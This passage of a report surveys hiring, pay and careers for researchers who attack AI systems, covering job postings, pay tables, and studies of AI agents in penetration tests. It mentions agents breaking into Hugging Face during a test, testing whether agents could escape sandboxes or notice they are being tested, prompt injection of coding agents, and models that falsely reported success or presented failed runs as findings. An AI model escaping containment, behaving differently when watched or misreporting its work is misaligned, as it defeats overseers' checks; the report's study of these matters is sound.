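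In August 2026, METR advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* to do more of this work and to investigate incidents. The month before, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test. The new employee would spend up to several weeks at a time inside a laboratory, usually with a few colleagues, reconstructing what agents did in such an incident. An incident can involve tens of thousands of actions, too many to read by hand, so the job includes building tools that use language models to sort the records.

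METR's posting is one of the few, from laboratories or their rivals, that require knowledge of both fields. Applicants must have investigated severe security incidents from start to finish, and must understand how laboratories train and deploy models well enough to work out why an agent misbehaved. However, the security experience METR requires is in forensics, which means reconstructing an intrusion from logs and other traces, and experience of analysing exploits is optional. A penetration tester knows how attackers think but may never have preserved evidence or written findings for a government.

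METR also needs to protect itself, because it runs unreleased models and holds the laboratories' confidential information. Earlier in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* job involves building the barriers that contain agents during tests, and finding and repairing flaws in METR's systems. It calls for seven years of experience in security, software or a related field. Experience in penetration testing and in red teaming AI systems is useful but not required.

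### A shortage of evaluators

In August 2026 METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organisation could raise the money it needed but could not find enough suitable staff. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that METR had 35 people, advertised salaries of up to $503,000 and ideally wanted to be many times larger.

METR's finances support the first half of that statement. That same month, it announced that donors had committed about $71 million in six months. Paying all 35 people $503,000 would cost about $17.6 million a year, so the new commitments alone would cover four years of salaries, though METR has other expenses.

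The shortage is only partly relevant to hybrid researchers, because METR hires many kinds of people and could fill much of the gap without anyone who knows how to hack. The $503,000 figure matches the top of the pay range for METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, who runs models on tasks, checks the results and explains them to outsiders. For this job METR wants a strong, quick software engineer with an eye for detail, and does not ask for security experience. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the lack of people especially limited research on how models reason internally, which is a job for machine-learning specialists.

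METR's president, Chris Painter, pointed to another possible cause, which is that METR pays salaries close to the laboratories' but has no shares to give. He thought more laboratory employees might join if regulation gave independent evaluators a definite role. If so, some of the people METR wants already work at the companies it evaluates.

### Security first at Apollo Research

Apollo Research, in London and San Francisco, tests models for most of the frontier laboratories. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while secretly working against them. It also sells Watcher, which monitors coding agents for other companies.

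Apollo Research takes the opposite approach to the UK institute in its August 2026 posting for an *AI Security Researcher*. Applicants need at least five years of hands-on security work and direct experience of offensive security. Experience with the security of AI systems is welcome but optional, and a formal background in AI safety research is "explicitly not required". The company says it needs security people who can learn about AI safety, rather than the reverse.

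One sample project at Apollo is to attack the isolated environments in which the company tests agents, to find out whether an agent could escape, steal data or realise that it was being tested. An agent that knows it is in a test may behave better than usual and make the results worthless. Another project is to list every way in which a coding agent with access to Apollo's passwords, code and network could harm the company, and compare it with a dishonest human employee who has the same access. The agent is less familiar to testers than the employee, since an outsider might take it over with a single prompt injection.

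Apollo's interviews may also appeal to testers. Candidates do a two-to-three-hour take-home task, for which they may use AI, then have three technical interviews and a talk with the chief executive. Apollo's interviews include no general coding tests, which candidates say are part of Anthropic's.

The two approaches seem to reflect each employer's work. The UK institute's researchers run experiments on models and publish the results, so weak statistics would make their findings unreliable. Apollo's new recruit has to secure a company and see each repair through, so an inexperienced engineer could do real damage. Neither posting shows whether it is easier to teach security to a machine-learning researcher or machine learning to a security specialist.

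### How the pay compares

| Employer and post | Place | Experience required | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Alan Turing Institute, offensive security researcher | London | Practical offensive security | £45,505–£51,465 |
| The Alan Turing Institute, head of the unit | London | Security practice | £70,179–£85,000 |
| UK AISI, misuse red team | London | Depends on level | £65,000–£145,000 |
| Apollo Research, AI security researcher | London or San Francisco | 5 years in security | £144,000–£188,000 or $214,000–$280,000 |
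| Gray Swan, red team engineer | US, remote | 1 year in AI red teaming or similar | $110,000–$185,000 (earlier up to $290,000) |
| METR, evaluation execution | Berkeley | Strong software engineering | $286,000–$503,000 |
| METR, application security | Berkeley | 7 years in security, software or similar | $328,000–$579,000 |
| METR, cyberforensics | Berkeley | Investigation of severe incidents | $402,048–$578,583 |

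In London, Apollo's lowest salary is almost the same as the UK institute's highest, and nearly three times the most the Turing Institute pays its offensive security researcher. The Turing Institute is therefore likely to lose an experienced tester to either of the others, unless the tester particularly wants to work on national security.

The UK institute's pension makes up some of the difference. The institute contributes an unusually generous 28.97% of base salary, but nothing on the technical allowance. An employee on £145,000 receives a base of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395. The contribution is worth about £21,600 a year at the top of the pay range and £11,500 at the bottom, or between 15% and 18% of total pay. Apollo matches some of its employees' retirement savings and gives them equity.

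METR's salaries are high even by the standards of the laboratories. METR describes them on its *Careers* page as competitive with those of top AI companies, and the published ranges support this. The minimum for the cyberforensics post is about the same as the maximum for Anthropic's safeguards red teamer, and both of METR's security posts can pay more than OpenAI's agent-products post, which pays at most $490,000. An employee who expects a laboratory's shares to rise sharply would still do better at the laboratory. METR's offer may be better for someone who doubts that the shares will rise sharply, or who doesn't want a financial stake in the companies under examination.

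METR also has an advantage in recruiting foreign researchers. It can probably sponsor them for an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, without being subject to the annual limit. Ordinary companies usually have to enter a lottery. A foreign graduate of an American doctoral programme might therefore start work at METR while a laboratory was still waiting for the lottery result.

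## How scarce the combination is, and whether AI will ease the shortage

METR has the money for more evaluators but cannot find enough, and commentators describe similar gaps across the security industry. Villamil (2026), in *AI security skills gap widens across Black Hat USA*, reports that the analyst Jon Oltsik expects organisations to need AI penetration testers to stress-test their agents. Such statements show that employers want these people, but not how many exist or how long vacancies last. Several organisations counted job postings or surveyed employers in 2026, but they asked broader questions, and none counted researchers who combine machine learning with offensive security.

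### Counts of job postings

The SANS Institute (2026) screened 10,643 job postings in September for a guide to careers in AI security. The guide describes ten roles, but employers advertise only four under their own titles: AI/ML security engineer, AI red team engineer, AI governance and security risk lead, and AI security architect. Five others are existing security jobs with added AI duties, and no employer has yet given the last one a title.

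The red team engineer is the role closest to a hybrid researcher, but SANS's summary of the guide gives no separate count for it. *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (Geller, 2026) cites SANS data showing that businesses are seeking "hundreds" of AI security specialists. That total includes governance staff, who don't do offensive work.

Figures in CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) suggest a rough upper limit of 2,500 US postings for jobs attacking AI systems from January to September. CyberSN, a recruitment firm, classifies postings by the work they describe and uses data without duplicate listings. It counted 235,786 cybersecurity postings in that period. Offensive work made up 4.6% of them, or about 10,800, and 23.3% of those, or roughly 2,500, mentioned AI or machine learning. Many of the 2,500 are probably for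 testers who use AI tools, so fewer must involve attacking AI systems. However, CyberSN may have missed some of the laboratories' research posts, which employers don't always describe as cybersecurity.

Less careful counts can be far off. The anonymous website Security Careers Help found 35 AI red-team postings in a sample of 640. At that rate, the whole American market would have had about 12,900 such postings, more than all the offensive postings CyberSN found. The website also reports that demand for offensive security has overtaken demand for defence, but CyberSN counted nine times as many defensive postings as offensive ones. The website's sample probably contained too many offensive jobs.

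The AI Workforce Consortium, which Cisco founded, found that 28.5% of cybersecurity job postings in the G7 countries required AI skills between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2% a year earlier (Help Net Security, *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year*). The share in the latest month was 29.7% (SiliconANGLE, *AI skills in cybersecurity job postings doubled as junior hiring stalls*, 2026). Five skills recurred in these postings: Python, writing prompts and managing what a model reads, AI security, coordinating agents, and running machine-learning systems. Of these, only AI security might involve attacking a model, and it also covers defence.

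By contrast, only 14.6% of CyberSN's American postings mentioned AI, half a percentage point less than a year earlier, and total postings fell by 26.4%. The consortium reported 9.5% growth in demand across the G7. The two organisations covered different months and countries and defined AI skills differently, so both could be right.

The consortium also found that postings with a senior title grew by 65% in the six months to March, while those with a junior title grew by 5.9%. Senior titles make up only 6.7% of all postings and junior titles 0.7%, because most titles give no level. If the pattern is real, it could make hybrid researchers harder to find in future. Rehberger had more than fifteen years of security experience before studying machine learning, and people who cannot get a first security job cannot build that experience.

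### Skills, headcount and the sellers of training

SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) presents a survey of 947 security leaders and recruiters by SANS and its certification body, GIAC. Asked to choose the greater problem, 60% picked "not having the right staff" and 40% picked "not enough staff". The gap was four points a year earlier.

Respondents had to choose one answer, so some organisations outside the 40% are also short of people. A company that cannot find a hybrid researcher could give either answer, since it lacks both a skill and an employee. The skills are also mostly those needed to defend ordinary companies. A bank whose staff cannot investigate an intrusion counts towards the 60%, even if it has never considered attacking a model.

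Using AI at work takes different skills from attacking AI systems. In a separate survey of 536 practitioners by the SANS Institute (2026), 61% used AI in red-team work. That would include someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a network scan but doesn't know what a gradient is or why successful attacks must be counted against total attempts.

SANS profits when employers conclude that their staff need training. Its careers guide matches each role to SANS courses and GIAC certificates, and GIAC announced four certifications focused on AI for 2026. The workforce survey also found that certificates had become the leading way to validate skills, which helps SANS sell them. This commercial interest may influence which questions SANS asks and which results it publicises, though it doesn't make the answers false. CyberSN's report of falling demand is more persuasive in this respect, because a recruitment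 firm would rather report that demand is rising.

### What would measure scarcity

Even an accurate count of open jobs would not show whether there is a shortage, because it doesn't measure how long jobs take to fill. In March 2026, SANS's chief of research, Rob T. Lee, found more than 2,500 active postings for AI/ML security engineers. If employers posted 2,500 jobs a month and took a month to fill each, about 2,500 would be open at any time. About the same number would be open if they posted only 420 a month and took six months to fill each, but only this second case would be a shortage.

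Time to fill is therefore a better measure. In the SANS and GIAC survey, 55% of senior security hires took six months or longer. Expert roles, for people with at least 15 years of experience, were the hardest to fill according to 27% of respondents, while 4% said entry-level jobs were. OpenAI's posting for an engineer to attack its agent products had also been open for six months. The need for an experienced hire could explain that delay by itself, since more than half of the senior hires in the survey took at least as long, so the posting isn't clear evidence that hybrid researchers are scarce.

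The number of qualified applicants per post would help separate the two explanations. A laboratory could count the candidates who passed the technical interviews for each of its red-team jobs, then do the same for equally senior jobs in ordinary security and in machine learning. Total applications would be less useful, because people can now have a model write dozens of them. The laboratories publish neither number.

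Researchers could also list everyone with a paper at a leading security conference in the past three years, do the same for machine-learning conferences, and count the names on both lists. The count would include people who study altered images and have never broken into a real system, and it would leave out Rehberger, who publishes on a blog. The review by Sinha and colleagues came close to such a count, but it compared the content of papers instead of their authors. Carlini's estimate of more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples suggests that people who can attack a model in a laboratory are not especially rare, though people who have also attacked real systems may well be.

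Pay may be another sign of scarcity. In American data for the same six months, the median advertised salary in cybersecurity postings that asked for AI skills was 14.9% above the median for all cybersecurity postings. Some of that premium may reflect seniority or the kind of company that asks for AI skills. OpenAI's salaries show no clear premium for the combination.

The available evidence indicates a shortage of experienced security people. There may be a more severe shortage of researchers who combine machine learning with offensive security, but nobody seems to have measured it.

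### Agents against ten professional testers

If AI can do part of a hybrid researcher's job, today's shortage may soon matter less. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of AI with professionals in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. The team, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan, paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to test a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals had ordinary student accounts and could work for up to ten hours during four days of access.

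The team tested six existing agents and ARTEMIS, a system it built, on the same network. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises others that work on separate targets at the same time, and another component checks whether each finding is relevant and reproducible. The team ran one version on GPT-5 and another on a mix of models from several companies, and scored the first ten hours of each run.

Each flaw earned points for its severity, from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical weakness, and for the difficulty of finding and exploiting it. Suppose a critical flaw rates 3 for finding and 5 for exploitation. A tester who exploited it would get 3 + 5 + 8 = 16 points. One who only confirmed that it existed would lose a fifth of the exploitation points instead of gaining them, for a total of 3 − 1 + 8 = 10. These are some of the results:

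| Place | Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixture of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

ARTEMIS's second place doesn't depend much on the scoring, since it would also have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone. The claim that it was much cheaper than a person rests on a weaker version. Lin and colleagues compare about $60 an hour for an average American penetration tester with $18 for the version that ran on GPT-5, which beat only half of the professionals, one of them by 0.2 points. The version that beat nine of them cost $59 an hour. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the team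 member who watched every run, ready to stop it.

The agents' errors show which skills they lacked. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords when the site had sent it back to the login page. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness in a remote-control tool with a graphical interface, while ARTEMIS reported some less serious faults in the same tool and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals abandoned because their browsers would not load it.

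In a follow-up, the team gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. Lin and colleagues concluded that the agent mainly struggled to recognise where a flaw might be, and could usually carry out the attack once it had done so. The agent therefore reduced the need for much of a tester's later labour, but a good tester's judgement about where to look was still valuable.

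Ten professionals are too few for a firm ranking, and the study gave them less time than the one or two weeks a normal test lasts. The university's IT staff knew about the study and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked. OpenAI supported the work with an unrestricted gift, and Gray Swan sells automated attacks. All the agents used models from 2025, which newer models have far surpassed.

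### A network with no planted way in

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The institute reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for the model to find.

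The results appear in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Completed runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
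| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but it may not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Still, $168 is less than three hours' pay for the average tester in Lin and colleagues' comparison, so an attacker or a researcher could afford several failures.

How the models got in matters more for the supply of researchers. They guessed where weaknesses might lie, tested those guesses, and wrote or fixed tools as they needed them. The institute called this "original and experimental security research" and reported that no earlier test on its networks had shown it. Agents in Lin and colleagues' study had struggled to recognise where flaws might be, but a year later newer models were finding routes that nobody had planted.

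Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test was easier than a real intrusion. Nobody was watching the network and responding, so the models didn't have to hide. A configuration error gave them more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. The network had no cloud services or real users, which left less to explore but also fewer ways in. The institute regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

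A test on real software and hardware gave a more mixed result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, 2 to 4.5 times the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category, "Elite". The most demanding security work may still need people, but models are improving quickly. The institute measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, counted in the time an expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its previous estimate of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, tasks would become almost six times as long in a year. Newer models have exceeded the projection.

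### Research that still needs a person

A hybrid researcher also has to choose a question, design an experiment and interpret the results. The research group Epoch AI tested models on similar work by giving them tasks its staff do and grading the results by its standard for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

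GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The same mistake would be particularly serious in research on attacks, because a researcher testing a defence would count attacks cut off by the text limit as attacks the defence had stopped. The defence would then look stronger than it was, like the ones Nasr and colleagues later broke.

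In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Still, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points above the best score from about three weeks earlier, in October, though the two rounds may not be comparable.

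None of Epoch's tasks involved attacking AI systems, and Epoch may set a high standard for judgement because it sells its own. Zero Energy also shows that models can do original work when the goal is well defined. A model trying to break into a network gets feedback on whether each idea works, but a model writing up a study gets none when it emphasises the wrong result.

### Two readings of cheaper hacking

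A study of attacks on email agents might take ten weeks of security work and ten weeks of experiments. If AI reduced the security work to one week, the study would take eleven weeks instead of twenty. A laboratory could then complete almost twice as many studies with the same total labour, but each would still need ten weeks from someone who can design experiments. On one reading, AI that speeds up the security work therefore makes machine-learning skill scarcer and more valuable.

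On the more optimistic reading, machine-learning researchers can now work alone, because they could ask an agent to map the software around a model and look for ways to break in. A laboratory would no longer have to find someone who knows both fields. Far more people know machine learning alone, so the shortage of hybrid researchers would largely disappear.

The disagreement is about how much security a researcher must know to supervise the agent. Sometimes they need to know very little. If the aim is to make an email assistant forward an invoice, the researcher can check whether the invoice arrived. But an agent can report a success that didn't happen, as ARTEMIS did with its logins, or stop at a minor flaw when a serious one is nearby. Someone who has never done a penetration test may not notice either mistake. A successful attack also doesn't show whether a real attacker could have had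 the access that the experiment assumed.

AI might also help penetration testers, since models are relatively good at coding and data analysis, skills that testers often lack. A tester could have an agent train a small model and run an attack on it thousands of times. But a tester who declares a flaw fixed after forty failed attempts to exploit it would probably also accept an experiment in which 22% of the runs never finished.

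Restricted access to AI models will limit how much they help both machine-learning researchers and security professionals. The institute tested the Astra models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. OpenAI gives the version that refuses fewer security requests only to approved users, whose activity it monitors. Two of the agents Lin and colleagues tried, including Claude Code, refused to carry out the penetration test. A machine-learning researcher at a university may therefore get much less help than one inside an AI laboratory, and established security professionals may find it easier to win approval than newcomers.

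Job postings don't yet show that AI is replacing testers. CyberSN recorded 26.6% fewer postings for penetration testers in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and 12.4% fewer for red teamers, but 9.9% more for application security engineers, whom it also counts as offensive. These changes cover only one quarter. Offensive work made up 4.6% of postings in both 2023 and 2026, so it has shrunk no faster than the rest of the profession. However, the share of offensive postings that mention AI rose by 4.8 percentage points in a year, and the share offering contract work instead of a permanent job almost doubled, to 9.7%.

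For now, the evidence favours the optimistic reading for repeat work, such as testing a new version of a product against known kinds of attack, because someone has already chosen the question and defined success. It favours the other reading for new research. Carlini, an expert in attacks, used a model to find kernel flaws he had never managed to find alone, but he knew which software to search and could recognise a real flaw. A researcher who knows less about security can also delegate the search, but will find it harder to judge the results.

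## Career ladders compared

Most people who attack AI systems advance on a career ladder that their employer designed for a different job. Laboratories rank research scientists and security engineers separately, universities use academic ranks, and start-ups and consultancies have less formal systems. Each ladder rewards different work, so how fast a researcher who combines machine learning and security rises depends partly on which ladder they join.

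### Security engineers

GitLab, which makes software for writing and releasing code, publishes detailed descriptions of its job levels. *Red Team Roles* lists the levels as red team engineer, senior, staff and principal. A senior engineer runs the attack equipment, writes public blog posts, mentors colleagues and helps interview candidates. A staff engineer also improves the team's methods and identifies tools the team should build. According to GitLab's *Security Engineer*, principal engineers influence the whole company's security strategy and lead projects across departments.

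Breaking into systems matters less at each higher level. GitLab writes that the red team's ultimate goal is "never to successfully attack a system" but to prepare the company for a real attack. From the senior level, an engineer can stay technical or become a red team manager and later a director.

GitLab encourages engineers at staff level and above to lead one larger project, which takes 20 to 40% of their time and ideally lasts six weeks to six months. It advises them to state the benefit in figures, such as a fix saving $74,000 in bug bounties, rather than claim it will make the company "more secure". By that standard, a tester who breaks an email agent should report how much the fix saved.

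The file-storage company Dropbox has five levels for security engineers, numbered IC2 to IC6 in its *Security Engineering Career Framework*. IC stands for individual contributor, an employee who manages nobody. IC5 is the staff level and IC6 is principal. According to Dropbox's *IC4 Security Engineer*, an engineer at that level leads work across several teams and has significant expertise in at least three areas of security, such as application security or incident response. Machine learning isn't among the examples, so a tester who learned statistics instead of a third area of security might have trouble reaching IC4. One spectacular discovery would not be enough either, because Dropbox's *What is Impact* requires consistent results over time for progress.

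### Research scientists

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes its research levels more openly than the laboratories do. It hires junior, senior, staff and principal research scientists for its misuse red team. It has five pay levels but doesn't state which titles correspond to which levels. Scientists usually have a strong publication record, while engineers are responsible for the speed and reliability of the experiments. Promotion therefore probably depends more on papers for scientists and more on reliable software for engineers.

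At Anthropic, senior researchers on the Frontier Red Team also set research strategy, decide which problems are worth solving and handle relations with other teams. Management becomes the main job one step higher, where the head of the team's cybersecurity work hires and directs researchers and programme managers, according to Anthropic's *Lead, Frontier Red Team*. Experience leading a research team helps but isn't required, so a strong researcher could get the post as a first management job.

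Offensive security experts can earn a manager's salary without managing people. The same job site lists an Anthropic management job, directing investigations into model distillation and fraud, at $375,000 to $455,000. Anthropic's safeguards red teamer and OpenAI's agent-products tester can earn similar salaries in non-management roles.

### Professors, start-ups and consultancies

American professors usually start as assistant professors, then become associate professors and later full professors. After about six years, the university decides whether to grant tenure, a permanent post, based mainly on papers, research funding, teaching and letters from outside experts. New professors have to manage people from the start because they must recruit, fund and supervise doctoral students. Tenure committees meet in private, so it is hard to know how they would weigh finding a flaw in a commercial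 product against publishing another paper. Rehberger's blog posts would probably count for little because they were not peer-reviewed.

A small start-up such as Gray Swan has room for only a few job levels, so its engineers are more likely to advance by taking over a client, a product or a new team. Lakera's *AI Security Engineer* role combined security assessments, new testing methods and client work, which larger employers often divide among several people. Consultancies commonly promote testers from consultant to senior consultant and then to principal consultant. Above that level, partners and directors usually have to win clients and lead staff.

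| Ladder | Typical rungs | Usual evidence for promotion | Managing people | Exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist | Junior, senior, staff, principal; team lead | Papers, sound experiments, choice of research questions | Optional until team lead | University, start-up, independent evaluator |
| Security engineer | Associate or intermediate, senior, staff, principal | Repaired flaws, tools others use, mentoring, projects across teams | Optional from senior | Red team manager, consultancy, laboratory |
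| Professor | Assistant, associate, full | Papers, funding, teaching, outside letters | Required from the start | Laboratory, start-up, or a second post alongside the chair |
| Start-up or consultancy | Engineer or consultant, senior, principal; partner or founder | Clients who return, new methods, published findings | Usually required near the top | Laboratory, or a larger company that buys the firm |

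The promotion evidence for professors and consultants reflects general practice.

### What "member of technical staff" hides

OpenAI and Anthropic give many employees the same title, member of technical staff, whatever their level. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in 2023 that the company did not want to "bucket people into researchers and engineers", according to *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*, a Business Insider article. The shared title suits researchers who combine machine learning with offensive security, because they don't have to choose one profession to describe themselves.

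The title "member of technical staff" indicates almost nothing about seniority. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, stepped down as Anthropic's chief product officer to join its technical staff. *What Is a Member of Technical Staff (MTS)?*, an article on the job site Simplify, notes that companies using the title still have internal levels, and that the title makes it harder for rivals to identify people to poach.

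Job postings confirm that the levels exist. For its safeguards red teamer, Anthropic ties the years of experience to an unnamed "internal job level". OpenAI describes its agent-products tester as "Principal-level" but omits "Principal" from the job title. The title of the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's listing, *Member of Technical Staff*, doesn't identify the kind of work either. The employee tests clients' agents, from agreeing on the scope to certifying the result.

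Even an ordinary job title can be misleading about seniority. Anthropic's July 2026 posting for a *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* lists nearly the same duties as an undated, probably older posting for a *Staff Red Team Engineer, Safeguards*. The job looks more junior without "Staff", but its minimum salary is $20,000 higher. It also requires experience of jailbreaking models, while the staff version listed AI security experience as optional. Anthropic may have opened the job to several levels, so a candidate should ask which one an offer is for.

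### A ladder for AI security

The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, comes closest to having a ladder for hybrid researchers. A graduate can start as an *Assistant AI Security Software Engineer* (2026), a post with no minimum experience requirement. The research posts rise from *Associate AI Security Researcher* (2026) to *AI Security Researcher* and then *Senior AI Security Researcher*. A separate group hires for the post of *Associate Machine Learning Engineer* (2026), which includes designing attacks on AI.

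| Post | Years needed with a bachelor's | With a master's | With a doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant AI security software engineer | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Associate AI security researcher | 3 | 1 | Not listed |
| Associate machine learning engineer | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| AI security researcher | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Senior AI security researcher | 10 | 8 | 5 |

A doctorate replaces six years of experience at the middle research rung and five at the senior one. On all three research rungs, the centre welcomes people who know only machine learning or only security, if they are willing to learn the other quickly. From the middle rung up, it also wants people who enjoy mentoring and teaching colleagues across the two fields. Everyone needs a US security clearance, which excludes many foreign researchers.

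Carnegie Mellon also seems to advertise for red teamers by level. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists a *Senior AI Red Team Engineer* there, who attacks models, software, hardware and networks, and mentors teammates. It also lists an *Associate AI Red Team Engineer* in Pittsburgh, with similar duties but no mentoring. The board doesn't name the associate's employer, but it is probably Carnegie Mellon too. An AI system wrote the board's summaries of both jobs, so they may leave out other differences.

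### Two applicants to one laboratory

Suppose a penetration tester and a researcher apply to Anthropic. The tester has a bachelor's degree, six years of experience, and several published bug reports, and spent the most recent year attacking clients' chatbots and agents. The researcher has just finished a doctorate in adversarial machine learning, with four papers on attacks against language-model agents, but has never tested a real company's website.

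| | Tester | New doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Best match | Red Team Engineer, Safeguards | Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber) |
| Likely level | About senior | Below senior |
| Main gap | Designing controlled experiments | Breaking into real systems |
| Evidence for the next level | Repairs and tools that several teams rely on, people mentored | A research direction of their own, results that other teams act on |

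The levels are estimates, since Anthropic doesn't publish its own. GitLab's senior level requires several years of experience imitating real attackers, which the tester could probably show. To reach GitLab's staff level, the tester would have to improve how the whole team works, not just find more flaws of the same kind.

The doctor needs experience testing websites to qualify for the safeguards job. The doctor could qualify for the Frontier Red Team if Anthropic accepts adversarial machine learning as the "deep expertise in cybersecurity or security research" it asks for. If it doesn't, the doctor could apply for Anthropic's temporary fellowship.

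The tester might also consider OpenAI's agent-products job, but would be one year short of the seven years it requires. The doctor would be better suited to OpenAI's research on automated red teaming.

The Software Engineering Institute would rank the two almost equally. Both are two years short of the experience required for its AI security researcher post, since the tester has six of the eight years needed and the PhD graduate needs two and has none. The tester could join as an associate researcher and the PhD graduate as an associate machine learning engineer. The difference in level may also be small at Anthropic, where both jobs in the table have a minimum salary of $320,000.

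### Committees that count different things

A hybrid researcher can do as much work as anyone else and still look below average to both research and security committees. For example, they might spend a year finding a serious flaw in an email agent, getting it repaired and writing a careful paper on why the attack worked. A research committee might compare that one paper with other candidates' three, while a security committee might compare the one repaired flaw with others' ten.

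Under the written criteria, researchers who combine machine learning with offensive security risk having part of their work undervalued. UK AISI puts papers ahead of red teaming, while GitLab's red team ladder and Dropbox's IC4 guide don't list academic papers as evidence for promotion. Carlini and Wagner met a similar reaction when a security conference rejected their best-known paper. But that decision was about a paper, and there is little public evidence of how promotion committees treat these researchers.

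GitLab reduces the problem with a separate ladder for security researchers. The ladder starts at the senior level, and researchers on it carry out focused studies, make recommendations and write public blog posts, according to GitLab's *Security Research Engineer Roles*. The company has also advertised for a *Staff Security Researcher* to study its AI products. A smaller employer without such a ladder could put one person from each field on the committee.

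Building tools is a safer choice for a researcher who must satisfy both kinds of committee. A program that runs an attack thousands of times helps a scientist measure the attack's success rate and an engineer check a repair.

### How companies in China treat red teamers

*Organization Matters*, the interview study of 17 people in and around red teaming in China, shows how little some employers value the work. The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Three were engineers who did red teaming alongside their main jobs. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team, which defends the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

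Finding a serious flaw was a career risk for some red team testers. Red teaming usually came after developers had finished the software, when such a discovery could delay its release. One participant's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the team should let the defenders win. Another participant's team switched off the sensors that supplied an AI weather service. The defenders could not repair the flaw, and furious managers ordered the team to stop. GitLab's stated goal of preparing the company removes some of that conflict, because an attack that the defenders stop is also a good result.

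Some of the work gave participants little chance to develop professionally. One participant checked a social media bot's output against assigned keywords. At another company, managers gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Participants reported little or no formal psychological support.

One red teamer raised the team's standing with a technique that colleagues could reuse. The red teamer needed large amounts of false information to test a model, and used ChatGPT to rewrite a few good examples in many ways. The whole team adopted the method and, according to the participant, began to lead the exercises instead of the blue team.

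The study is a poor guide to promotion at a frontier laboratory. The researchers recruited many participants through other participants and asked about daily work, tools and stress, not promotion. Much of the testing concerned harmful content and resembled content moderation more than hacking. The study cites earlier research, not limited to China, in which employees who took on responsible-AI work found that it rarely advanced their careers. First-hand accounts from elsewhere, such as Carlini's and Rehberger's, explain why people changed jobs or subjects but not how a committee decided to promote them.

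### Work that outsiders cannot see

Confidential work can count towards promotion inside a company, because managers can read the reports and check the fixes, but it is much less useful to someone changing jobs. If the company uses the same job title at every level, outsiders cannot see promotions either, so the next employer would have to rely on references and its own technical tests.

Before starting a job, employees can protect themselves by agreeing on what they may publish. GitLab makes this easier by including public blog posts in its senior red teamers' duties. Professors are less affected because their promotion depends on published work.

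### Contract work

Part-time contracts are easier to get than staff posts but may not lead to one. Claru's *AI Safety Red Teamer* (2026) pays $35 to $45 an hour for testing models against a list of known kinds of failure. Less than two weeks later, the company advertised *Prompt Attack Researcher* (2026) with the same summary of the role and a top rate of $50. A contractor with the title "researcher" may therefore not get to choose any research questions.

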